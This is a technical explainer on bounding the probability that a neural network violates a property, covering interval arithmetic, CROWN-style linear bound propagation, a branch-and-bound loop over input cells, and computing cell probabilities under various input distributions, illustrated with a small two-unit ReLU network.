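# Bounding the probability that a neural network violates a property by dividing up its input space

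## The quantity to be bounded and how one region is certified

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Given a trained network whose inputs follow a known probability distribution, it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network's output breaks a stated rule. The inputs may be images with sensor noise, the positions of nearby aircraft, or the attributes of credit applicants.

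One family of methods divides the input space into regions and tries to prove, for each region, that the property holds everywhere or fails everywhere in it. These methods then add up the probabilities of the regions where a proof succeeded. They depend on the single-region proofs, and most of the techniques for those come from older work on the simpler question of whether a network can violate the property at all.

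### The violation probability

A plain feedforward network alternates between linear layers, which take weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and an activation function, which acts on each sum separately. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose such a network sorts images, and the property is that the score for the correct class exceeds the score for some other class. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves a single number that is negative when the property fails. The subtraction is itself a weighted sum, so one can merge it into the last layer. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, do this for any property that amounts to a linear inequality on the outputs. Where several conditions must hold together, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic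 Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, take the minimum of the corresponding numbers. Either way the network and its property collapse into one function f with one output, and the quantity of interest is the violation probability

$$p = \mathbb{P}_x[f(x) < 0],$$

where x follows the stated input distribution. An input with f(x) exactly zero counts as safe. Wang and Tsiotras draw the line on the other side and demand f(x) > 0, which makes a difference only if the network outputs exactly zero with positive probability. That can happen, because a ReLU network may be flat over a whole region.

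An ordinary verifier determines whether any input in a given set violates the property, but not the probability p of a violation. If it proves that none does, p is zero, but if it finds a violation, p could be almost anything. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. At the input (1, 0) the output is −5, so a verifier reports a violation. They checked a grid with a spacing of 0.01 and found that 8,951 of the 10,201 points, or 87.7%, violated the property. The verifier would give the same answer for a network that failed only in one small corner of the input space. Marzari and colleagues say the count could be used to choose the safest of several models.

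The violation rate is the fraction of the input volume that violates the property, which equals the violation probability when inputs are uniformly distributed. Under other distributions, the two can differ greatly because a large violating region may contain only inputs that almost never occur.

### A small network with a known answer

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

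with inputs uniform on the unit square. It is small enough to solve by hand. The first unit switches on where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and the second where x₁ exceeds x₂. Those two boundaries are the diagonals of the square, and they cut it into four triangles. Inside each triangle f is an ordinary linear function, so the violating part of each is a simple polygon.

| Triangle | Units switched on | f on the triangle | Where f is negative | Area of that part |
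|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | none | 0.5 | nowhere | 0 |
| Top | first | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | 1/16 |
| Bottom | second | 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 | 1/16 |
| Right | both | 1.5 − 2x₁ | x₁ > 0.75 | 3/16 |

The right-hand triangle contributes a trapezoid of width 1/4 with parallel sides of 1/2 and 1, so its area is 3/16. The top triangle contributes an area of 1/16, half of a corner triangle of area 1/8, and the bottom triangle contributes the same by symmetry. The total is p = 5/16, or 0.3125. The function ranges from −0.5, its value along the whole edge x₁ = 1, to 0.5.

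This method amounts to listing every on/off pattern of the units and solving each one. With k units there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, and even the yes/no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an exact verifier, can need several hours to answer one robustness question on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. The practical alternative is to enclose f between bounds that are quick to compute but may be loose.

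### Interval arithmetic

Take a cell, meaning one region of a partition of the input space, and let it be a box: each input has a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic carries such limits through the network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the smallest conceivable value combines the lower limit of every input that has a positive weight with the upper limit of every input that has a negative one. In symbols, if z lies between the vectors z̲ and z̅, then

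$$[W]^{+}\underline{z} + [W]^{-}\overline{z} + b \;\le\; Wz + b \;\le\; [W]^{+}\overline{z} + [W]^{-}\underline{z} + b,$$

where [W]⁺ keeps the positive weights and [W]⁻ the negative ones. ReLU never decreases, so one applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as four evaluations of the network, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

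The resulting interval [ℓ, u] for f places the cell in one of three classes. The cell is safe if ℓ ≥ 0 and violating if u < 0, since every point in it then violates the property. Otherwise the cell is undecided. It may contain both safe and violating inputs, or the bounds may be too loose.

In the example, with the whole unit square as the cell, both weighted sums range over [−1, 1]. After the ReLU each lies in [0, 1], and subtracting both from 0.5 gives the interval [−1.5, 0.5]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is 1 below the true minimum. The output could reach −1.5 only if both ReLU outputs equaled 1 at the same input, but the first equals 1 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, 0).

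Interval arithmetic loses this because it treats the two sums as free to vary separately, although both depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem, and its simplest case is x − x. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that for x between 0 and 1, interval subtraction gives [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. In a deep network the overestimate accumulates, since each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before.

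*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reduces the loss by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs, such as x + 2y, through the layers and turning them into numbers as late as possible. Linear bound propagation extends this idea.

### Linear bound propagation

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, define the goal in general terms: find two linear functions of the input with

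$$\underline{a}^{\top}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}^{\top}x + \overline{b} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the cell.}$$

The standard algorithm is CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. DeepPoly, from about the same time, is a close relative.

CROWN starts with a range [l, u] for each preactivation, the value that enters a ReLU unit. If l ≥ 0, the unit outputs its preactivation unchanged throughout the cell, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Neither case needs approximation. A unit with l < 0 < u is called unstable and does need it, because ReLU has a kink at 0 and no single straight line matches it over the whole range.

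For an unstable unit CROWN puts one line above the kinked graph and another below it. The line above joins the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l).$$

No lower line could bound the graph from above, because an upper bound must lie on or above both end points. Any line a·y with slope a between 0 and 1 bounds the graph from below. The area between such a line and the graph is (1 − a)u²/2 + a·l²/2, which is smallest at slope 1 if u is larger than |l| and at slope 0 if u is smaller. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope for each unit by this rule.

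Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. In experiments on image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN could prove the classification stable within a radius around an image that was 19% to 26% larger on average than Fast-Lin's, but it took roughly twice the computing time.

Now the lines have to combine into a bound on the output. CROWN does this backwards, from the last layer to the first. Suppose it has already reached a lower bound on f of the form c·ReLU(y) + d, where y is the vector of preactivations in some layer. Wherever a coefficient in c is positive, replacing the ReLU by its lower line keeps the bound valid. Wherever the coefficient is negative, the upper line must go in, because a negative multiple of something too large is too small. Write the chosen line for unit i as sᵢyᵢ + tᵢ. Since y = Wz + b, where z is the output of the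 previous layer, the bound becomes

$$f(x) \;\ge\; (c \odot s)^{\top} W z + (c \odot s)^{\top} b + c^{\top} t + d,$$

with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The right-hand side is a linear function of z, and the same step applies again one layer down until only the network's inputs remain. An upper bound on f works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

The last step is to minimize a linear function over a box. This requires no search because each input contributes separately. One sets each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative.

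Both units of the example are unstable on the unit square, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (y + 1)/2 for each. Both enter f with a negative coefficient, and the lower bound therefore uses the upper lines:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; 0.5 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = -x_1.$$

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic, and the minimum over the square is −1 instead of −1.5. This is still below the true minimum of −0.5 because at x₁ = 1 the two upper lines sum to 1.5, while the preactivations are x₂ and 1 − x₂, so the ReLU outputs always sum to 1.

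The upper bound on f uses the lower lines, and here u and |l| are equal, so the area rule is tied between slopes 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' version of the rule then takes slope 1, while Boetius and colleagues' version takes slope 0. With slope 0 the upper bound is the constant 0.5, which is the exact maximum of f, and the linear bounds on the whole square come to [−1, 0.5]. With slope 1 the upper bound is 1.5 − 2x₁, whose maximum of 1.5 is much looser. But this bound is below zero wherever x₁ exceeds 0.75, so it proves that a quarter of the square violates the property, which the constant bound cannot do. All later calculations on this network use slope 0 when u and |l| are equal.

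Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a computer can also search for slopes that tighten the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a gradient-based procedure for this, now usually called α-CROWN. The bound remains valid whenever the search stops. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that each update requires another full backward pass through the network. DeepPoly is the special case with no updates and every slope set to 0 or 1.

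The search would not tighten either bound in the example. With slopes a₁ and a₂, the largest value of the upper bound is 0.5 + max(a₁, a₂), so 0 is already the best choice for both slopes. The lower bound, which is the loose one, contains only upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

In a deeper network, the preactivation ranges must also be computed. Interval arithmetic does this quickly. Running CROWN for each layer in turn, treating its preactivations as outputs, gives tighter ranges, but the repeated runs make the running time grow with the square of the depth, as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute per input on one processor core. Graphics processors have since increased the scale, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, reports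 that one such processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU. For smooth functions such as tanh, tangents and chords replace the two lines. Xu and colleagues automated the procedure for networks of arbitrary structure in an open-source library, auto_LiRPA, and Boetius and colleagues build their probabilistic verifier on this library.

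### Sound, probably sound and complete

A bound is sound if it always holds. Interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation both give sound bounds, because each step replaces a quantity with a provable lower or upper bound on it. A sound bound can still be loose. In the example, [−1.5, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.5] are both correct.

A probably sound bound holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because it relies on random samples. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound if it computes certain probabilities exactly. The exact calculation is slow in high dimensions, so in their experiments they estimated those probabilities by random sampling. Their reported results are therefore only probably sound, with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all problems.

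Boetius and colleagues call a verifier complete if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. For the unit square it returns [−1, 0.5], which neither proves nor refutes the property, and running it again returns the same interval. Branch and bound, which repeatedly splits undecided cells and bounds the pieces, can restore completeness under conditions on how the cells are split.

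For probabilities, a complete method decides a statement such as "p is at most 0.4" in finitely many steps, but it need not compute p itself. In the example, the violating region has slanted sides, so no finite collection of boxes fills it exactly. A method that cuts the square into boxes can therefore get as close as one likes to p = 5/16 without reaching it.

### Why smaller regions give tighter bounds

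The gap between the upper line and the ReLU graph is widest at the kink, where it equals u|l|/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width of the preactivation range. As the cell shrinks, both the range and the gap narrow. If the range moves entirely to one side of zero, the unit becomes stable and the gap disappears.

Unlike on the whole square, both units are stable on the small cell where x₁ lies in [7/8, 1] and x₂ in [3/8, 5/8], because both preactivations there range over [0.25, 0.625]. Linear bound propagation therefore recovers f = 1.5 − 2x₁ exactly on this cell.

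| | Whole square | Small cell |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−0.75, 0] |
| Linear bounds | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, −0.25] |
| True range | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, −0.25] |

Linear bounds prove that the network violates the property everywhere in the small cell. Interval arithmetic leaves the cell undecided because its upper bound is exactly 0, and proving a violation requires an upper bound below 0. The dependency problem remains even when the network has no kinks within a cell, so interval arithmetic needs smaller cells to compensate.

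Shrinking a region can loosen its bound, though. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit with preactivation range [−3, 2], where the slope rule chooses 0 and gives an exact lower bound of 0. On the smaller range [−1, 2], the rule chooses slope 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. An implementation can avoid this by keeping the earlier bound, since a bound that holds on a cell also holds on every part of it.

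The bounds do tighten over many splits. Boetius and colleagues prove this for CROWN using a cruder interval method whose bounds always contain CROWN's and whose output width is at most a constant multiple of the width of the box. In the example, the constant is 4. If the longest side of a cell is w, each preactivation range is at most 2w wide, and f is a constant minus two such terms, so the bounds on f are at most 4w apart. An undecided cell has a lower bound below zero and an upper bound at or above zero, so f is between −4w and 4w everywhere inside it. With sides of 1/16, every undecided cell lies where f is between −1/4 and 1/4, in a band around the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Halving the sides again halves that range of values.

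## Adding up settled cells to bound the probability

Branch and bound can turn proofs about single cells into lower and upper bounds on the violation probability p. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, ICML 2025) presents PV, a verifier that does this with a core loop called ProbabilityBounds.

### The loop

ProbabilityBounds keeps a list of open cells and two running totals. The safe mass S is the total probability of the cells found safe so far, and the violating mass V is the total for the cells found violating.

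```
open ← { the whole input space }
S ← 0,  V ← 0

repeat:
    take a batch of up to N cells out of open
    for every cell C in the batch, in parallel:
        compute ℓ and u with ℓ ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in C
        if ℓ ≥ 0:       S ← S + P(C)          (safe)
        else if u < 0:  V ← V + P(C)          (violating)
        else:           cut C in two and put both pieces into open
    report  V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S
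```

The loop reports a new interval after every batch and runs until the surrounding program stops it because the interval is good enough. Boetius and colleagues state the algorithm for the safe probability, so their interval is [S, 1 − V], with the same totals S and V. By default, they take the N open cells with the highest probability, because settling those would narrow the interval most.

Once a cell is settled, the loop keeps only its probability. This saves memory, but it leaves no list of settled cells that someone else could check afterwards.

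### Why the interval is correct

If every pair of bounds ℓ and u is valid, then V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S at every report. At the start, V and S are both 0, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

After any number of rounds, let 𝒱 be the union of all violating cells so far and 𝒮 the union of all safe cells. A cell enters 𝒱 only if its upper bound is below zero, so f is negative at every point of 𝒱. Therefore 𝒱 is a subset of the violating inputs, and

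$$V = \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{V}) \le \mathbb{P}[f(x) < 0] = p.$$

A cell enters 𝒮 only if its lower bound is at least zero, so 𝒮 is a subset of the safe inputs, and

$$S = \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{S}) \le \mathbb{P}[f(x) \ge 0] = 1 - p,$$

which rearranges to p ≤ 1 − S. This completes the proof.

The totals equal the probabilities of the two unions only if no probability is counted twice. Halving a box produces two boxes that share a face, but that face has probability zero because Boetius and colleagues assume that every continuous input has a probability density.

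The proof holds whichever cells the loop takes first, wherever it cuts them, and however loose the bounds are. Bad choices slow the loop down but cannot make the interval wrong. The proof does assume that the computer calculates each P(C) exactly, but in practice it adds up many rounded numbers. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that an implementation must allow for rounding errors in these sums and leave that to future extensions. Rounding the bounds on f can also cause errors, since a true lower bound of −10⁻¹⁷ that rounds to 0 would put a cell into the wrong total.

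### Stopping at any time

Because the claim holds after every round, the loop can stop after any round and keep the latest interval. Boetius and colleagues contrast this with ProVe_SLR, a verifier that computes the violation rate exactly instead of refining bounds on it. A rough interval is often enough. For example, to decide whether p is at most 0.4, the loop can stop as soon as 1 − S is at most 0.4, which proves the statement, or V exceeds 0.4, which refutes it.

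The interval never widens, because the loop only adds to S and V. CROWN can give a looser bound on a piece of a cell than on the whole cell, but this can only delay progress, because the loop cuts undecided cells and never revisits settled ones.

The width of the interval is (1 − S) − V, the undecided mass. The true probability p can lie anywhere in the interval, and the bounds give no reason to expect it near the midpoint.

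### Many cells at once

Each cell's contribution to the total does not depend on the other cells, so the loop can bound all cells of a batch at the same time. Bound propagation on a box consists mostly of matrix multiplications with the network's weights. For N boxes, a program stacks the N lower corners into one array and the N upper corners into another, then runs the same multiplications on every row, keeping separate preactivation ranges and slopes for each. This is much faster than N separate runs, especially on graphics processors.

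The first batch contains only one cell, and the number of open cells can at most double in each round, so a batch of 1,024 cells can't be full before the eleventh round. A large batch also includes some low-probability cells that a one-at-a-time loop would have left for later, so some of the extra work done in the same time is less useful.

PV adds a second layer of parallelism for statements that involve several probabilities, such as the ratios in fairness rules. It runs a separate ProbabilityBounds loop for each probability on its own processor core or graphics processor.

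### The small network, cell by cell

The running example is f = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, with p = 5/16 = 0.3125. Replacing x₂ by 1 − x₂ swaps the two units and leaves f unchanged, so f on the top half of the square mirrors f on the bottom half. The table lists the whole square first, then cells from the bottom half only.

| x₁ | x₂ | Linear bounds on f | Range from these bounds | Result |
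|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | −x₁ ≤ f ≤ 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] | undecided |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | f ≥ 0.25 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | at least 0 | safe |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0.75 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ f ≤ 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | [−0.75, 0.5] | undecided |
| [0.75, 1] | [0, 0.5] | f ≤ 1.5 − 2x₁ | at most 0 | violating |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] | 2/3 − 4x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 ≤ f ≤ 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | [−1/3, 0.5] | undecided |

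The bounds on the whole square settle nothing, so p lies in [0, 1].

Now cut the square into quarters. In the bottom left quarter the first preactivation, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is never positive, so the first unit is off. The second preactivation ranges over [−0.5, 0.5], and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.25. Subtracting this line from 0.5 gives the lower bound in the table. Its minimum is 0, at the corner (0.5, 0), and since an output of zero counts as safe, the quarter is safe. The top left quarter has the lower bound 0.75 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, whose minimum is also 0. The safe mass is now 0.5, so p lies in [0, 0.5]. (ProbabilityBounds cuts one side at a time, so it would first bound the left and right halves of the square, and neither of them settles.)

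Next, cut both right-hand quarters at x₁ = 0.75. In the outer strip of the bottom quarter the second unit is on throughout. The first preactivation ranges over [−0.25, 0.5], so the slope rule picks slope 1 for the lower line. The upper bound on f is then

$$0.5 - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) = 1.5 - 2x_1,$$

which is negative wherever x₁ exceeds 0.75. The outer strip of the top quarter has the same upper bound. Interval arithmetic would not have been enough here, as its upper bound on both strips is 0.25.

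On the line x₁ = 0.75, the upper bound is exactly 0, so the test u < 0 fails. It should fail, because f is 0 on part of that line and those points are safe. But the line has probability zero, so assigning it to the neighboring cell on the left doesn't change the strip's probability. Every remaining point of the strip violates the property, so the strip's whole probability can go into V. The two strips have an area of 0.125 each, so V = 0.25 and p lies in [0.25, 0.5].

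An implementation that applies the test literally is slower. It halves each strip, proves that the outer half is violating, and again finds an upper bound of 0 on the inner half. Its violating mass from these strips grows from 0.125 to 0.1875 to 0.21875 and so on, approaching 0.25 without reaching it.

Two more rounds show how uneven progress can be.

| Round | Cells | S | V | Interval for p | Undecided mass |
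|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole square | 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 2 | four quarters | 0.5 | 0 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| 3 | right-hand quarters, cut at x₁ = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| 4 | undecided strips, cut at half their height | 0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| 5 | all four pieces, cut at x₁ = 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.4375] | 0.1875 |

The fourth round settles no cells. In the bottom strip, the piece with x₂ below 0.25 contains both safe and violating inputs. The bounds there are exact, with f = 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ ranging from −0.25 to 0.25, so only more cuts can help. The piece with x₂ above 0.25 contains only safe inputs, but the first unit is unstable on it and the lower bound is −0.125, too low to prove it safe. One more cut tightens the bound enough to prove the left half of that piece safe.

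### Why one counterexample does not settle a cell

An ordinary verifier can use almost the same loop, but it reports a violation and stops as soon as it finds a cell with an upper bound below zero, because every point in that cell is a counterexample. ProbabilityBounds instead adds the cell's probability to V and continues with the remaining cells.

A single violating point in an undecided cell does not show that the whole cell violates the property. At (0.75, 0) the example network outputs −0.25, so the undecided strip with x₁ in [0.5, 0.75] and x₂ in [0, 0.5] contains a counterexample, but only a quarter of the strip violates the property. If the loop counted every cell with a counterexample as violating, this strip and its mirror image would raise V to 0.5. The true probability is 0.3125, so V would no longer be a valid lower bound.

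A single counterexample has probability zero when the inputs are continuous. To get a nonzero probability, one needs a region around it where f is provably negative, which is a violating cell. A counterexample can still save computation, since a cell that contains one cannot be safe and there is no need to compute the lower bound of f on that cell.

With discrete inputs, such as age in whole years, a single point can have positive probability. Repeatedly cutting a bounded cell eventually isolates each combination of values in its own cell. The lower and upper bounds are equal on a cell with only one point, so that cell is settled.

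### Outputs exactly at the threshold

In the example, f equals 0 only along line segments, which have probability zero. Boetius and colleagues' proof that the interval shrinks to a single number requires f to equal 0 with probability zero. Where f is positive, small enough cells get a positive lower bound, and where f is negative, they get a negative upper bound. If f is exactly 0 over a region of positive probability, the bounds there close in on 0, but the lower bound may stay slightly below 0 however small the cells become, so those cells may never be settled.

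The x − x case of the dependency problem shows this. Suppose a network with one input between 0 and 1 computes ReLU(x₁) in two separate units and subtracts one from the other, so that p = 0. On a cell of width w, interval arithmetic gives the range [−w, w], so no cell ever settles. The interval for p stays at [0, 1] however long the loop runs, which is correct but useless. Linear bound propagation cancels the two units and proves safety immediately, though in a larger network a rounding error of −10⁻¹⁷ in the lower bound would bring the problem back.

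The fix is to require f ≥ ε instead of f ≥ 0, for a small positive ε. Boetius and colleagues choose ε so that f equals ε with probability zero. This is always possible because a network has only finitely many flat regions. In the two-unit network with ε = 0.01, interval arithmetic then settles every cell narrower than 0.01.

However, the margin settles all the cells in the flat region as violating. The loop now bounds the probability that f < ε, which is 1 for this network, while p is 0. An upper bound on this probability is still a valid upper bound on p, because every input with f < 0 also has f < ε. Requiring f ≥ −ε instead counts the flat region as safe and gives guaranteed lower bounds on p rather than upper bounds.

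Boetius and colleagues call their assumption only mildly restrictive. That seems fair for a network like the running example, where a margin of 0.01 raises the probability from 0.3125 to about 0.3200. The description is less accurate for a network that ends in a ReLU, because such a network can output exactly 0 over much of its input space.

A similar difficulty arises for statements about p. In the running example, the loop never proves the true statement "p is at most 5/16", because boxes cannot fill the slanted regions exactly. A small margin again helps, and the loop can prove "p is at most 0.32" in finitely many steps.

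### Partial information in undecided cells

ProbabilityBounds counts an undecided cell as wholly undecided, even when its linear bounds settle part of it. In the strip with x₁ in [0.5, 0.75] and x₂ in [0, 0.5], the lower bound 2/3 − 4x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 is at least zero wherever x₂ ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which is half of the strip. The upper bound 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ is negative wherever x₂ < x₁ − 0.5, which is a quarter of the strip. Counting these settled parts in the strip and its mirror image would narrow the interval from [0.25, 0.5] to [0.3125, 0.375] without another cut, and the lower end would equal the true probability.

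Wang and Tsiotras use this kind of information in BaB-prob, which gives each branch a lower and an upper probability bound. But the settled parts have slanted sides, so their probabilities are generally much harder to compute than the probability of a box.

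## Computing the probability of a cell

Each time ProbabilityBounds settles a cell C, it adds P(C) to the safe or the violating mass. In the running example, inputs are uniform on the unit square, so P(C) is the area of C. For other input distributions, how hard P(C) is to compute depends largely on the shape of C, and boxes are by far the easiest.

### Boxes

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box with sides [aᵢ, bᵢ] is a product of one-dimensional probabilities,

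$$P(C) = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(F_i(b_i) - F_i(a_i)\bigr),$$

where Fᵢ(t) is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of input i, the probability that this input is at most t. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each factor is

$$P(a \le x \le b) = \tfrac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right].$$

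The error function erf has no elementary formula, but numerical libraries compute it to nearly full machine precision. A box with 100 inputs needs 200 evaluations of erf, which take much less computation than bounding the network on that box.

Suppose the two inputs of the running example are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The violating strip with x₁ in [0.75, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.5] then has probability 0.1359 × 0.4772, or about 0.065, compared with 0.125 under the uniform distribution. The proof that f is negative on the strip still holds, because bounds on f depend only on the cell. A program that stored its settled cells could therefore reuse them for a new distribution.

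For a discrete input, the probability of a cell is the sum of the probabilities of the values in it. When a cell is split, the parts must not share a value, or the algorithm would count that value twice. Boetius and colleagues halve an integer range and round the two new limits, so ages 30 to 39 become 30 to 34 and 35 to 39.

Networks usually receive a category as several inputs, one per possible value, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. These inputs are not independent, so the product formula would give a positive probability to impossible combinations, such as two categories at once. Treating the group as a single variable avoids this. A cell that fixes one indicator at 1 gets the probability of that category, and the cell that fixes it at 0 gets the remaining probability.

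Boetius and colleagues accept any input distribution for which the probability of a box has a closed form, including many with dependent inputs. A mixture chooses one of several component distributions at random, so the probability of a box is the weighted average of its probabilities under the components. A Bayesian network gives the distribution of each variable conditional on a few others. Suppose 70% of credit applicants have a job and income is Gaussian with parameters that depend on employment. The cell "employed, income between 30,000 and 40,000" then has probability 0.7 times the probability of that income range for employed applicants, which can be computed with the error function. If the cell does not fix employment, its probability also includes the corresponding product for unemployed applicants. Each further discrete variable that the cell does not fix multiplies the number of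 products by the number of values the variable can take. If income depended on a continuous variable such as years of schooling, the sum would become an integral, which usually has no closed form.

### Correlated Gaussian inputs

A box has no closed-form probability under a Gaussian distribution with correlated inputs. Boetius and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network. If the inputs z have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, one finds a matrix A with Σ = AAᵀ and writes

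$$z = Ax + \mu,$$

where the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. This is a linear layer, so one can put it in front of the network and verify the longer network with x as its input. The violation probability does not change, and every cell is now a box in x.

In the running example, take means of 0.5, standard deviations of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6. One possible choice of A gives z₁ = 0.5 + 0.25x₁ and z₂ = 0.5 + 0.15x₁ + 0.2x₂, and the network becomes

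$$f = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_1 - 0.2x_2).$$

The matrix A is not unique, because AR gives the same covariance for any rotation R. Here z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are independent, so another choice of A gives f = 0.5 − ReLU(0.447x₁) − ReLU(0.224x₂). Each unit then depends on only one input, and cutting x₁ and x₂ at zero makes both units stable in every cell. Every valid A gives the same p, but some need far fewer cells than others.

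*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same transformation but describes it geometrically, as cells aligned with the covariance. Boxes in x correspond to slanted boxes in the original inputs. Its method requires a full-rank covariance matrix. The added linear layer also works without full rank, and A can then have fewer columns than rows, which reduces the number of inputs.

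### One linear bound over a whole region

A linear bound can say something about p even without any splitting. Suppose L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) everywhere in the region from which the inputs come. Wherever f is negative L is negative too, and wherever U is negative so is f. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}[U(x) < 0] \;\le\; p \;\le\; \mathbb{P}[L(x) < 0].$$

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is an early probabilistic verifier built on this inequality, with linear bounds from Fast-Lin and CROWN. On the unit square of the running example, the slope-1 bound U = 1.5 − 2x₁ is negative with probability 0.25, and L = −x₁ is negative with probability 1. This gives p ∈ [0.25, 1], whereas the plain test gives [0, 1].

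Both probabilities concern a single weighted sum L(x) = aᵀx + b, so the region where L is negative is a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. For independent inputs one can compute the distribution of the sum by combining the inputs one at a time (a convolution), which Weng and colleagues recommend only when there are few of them. Gaussian inputs are easier because any weighted sum of them is Gaussian. If L has mean m = aᵀμ + b and variance s² = aᵀΣa, then

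$$\mathbb{P}[L(x) < 0] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,s}\right),$$

and correlations between the inputs cause no difficulty.

However, Weng and colleagues write this formula with an approximation sign when they apply it to noisy images. Their linear bounds hold only while every pixel stays within a radius ε of its original value, and Gaussian noise is unbounded. They cap the standard deviation at ε/3, which keeps the noise within the radius 99.7% of the time for a single pixel. But an image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels. With independent noise at the cap, all of them stay within the radius with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. A sound version would have to add the probability of leaving the region to the upper bound and subtract it from the lower bound, which would make both bounds useless here.

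### A concentration inequality for bounded inputs

For independent inputs that stay within ε of their means, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact distribution. If L has mean m > 0, then

$$\mathbb{P}[L(x) < 0] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

To derive it, let Wᵢ be −aᵢ times the deviation of input i from its mean. Then L = m − ΣWᵢ, so L can be negative only if ΣWᵢ exceeds m. For any s > 0,

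$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl[\sum_i W_i \ge m\Bigr] \le e^{-sm}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{s\sum_i W_i}\bigr] = e^{-sm}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{sW_i}\bigr].$$

The inequality is Markov's, and the equality holds because the inputs are independent. Each Wᵢ has mean zero and lies between −cᵢ and cᵢ, with cᵢ = ε|aᵢ|. On this interval, the curve exp(sw) lies on or below the straight line joining its end points, and averaging that line gives 𝔼[exp(sWᵢ)] ≤ cosh(scᵢ), which is at most exp(s²cᵢ²/2). The exponent is then −sm + s²ε²Σaᵢ²/2, and substituting s = m/(ε²Σaᵢ²), which minimizes it, gives the result. Weng and colleagues also assume that each input is symmetric around its mean, which this derivation does not need.

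The same argument works inside a box because independent inputs remain independent when conditioned on the box. If wᵢ is the length of side i and m is the mean of L within the box, the bound becomes exp(−2m²/Σaᵢ²wᵢ²).

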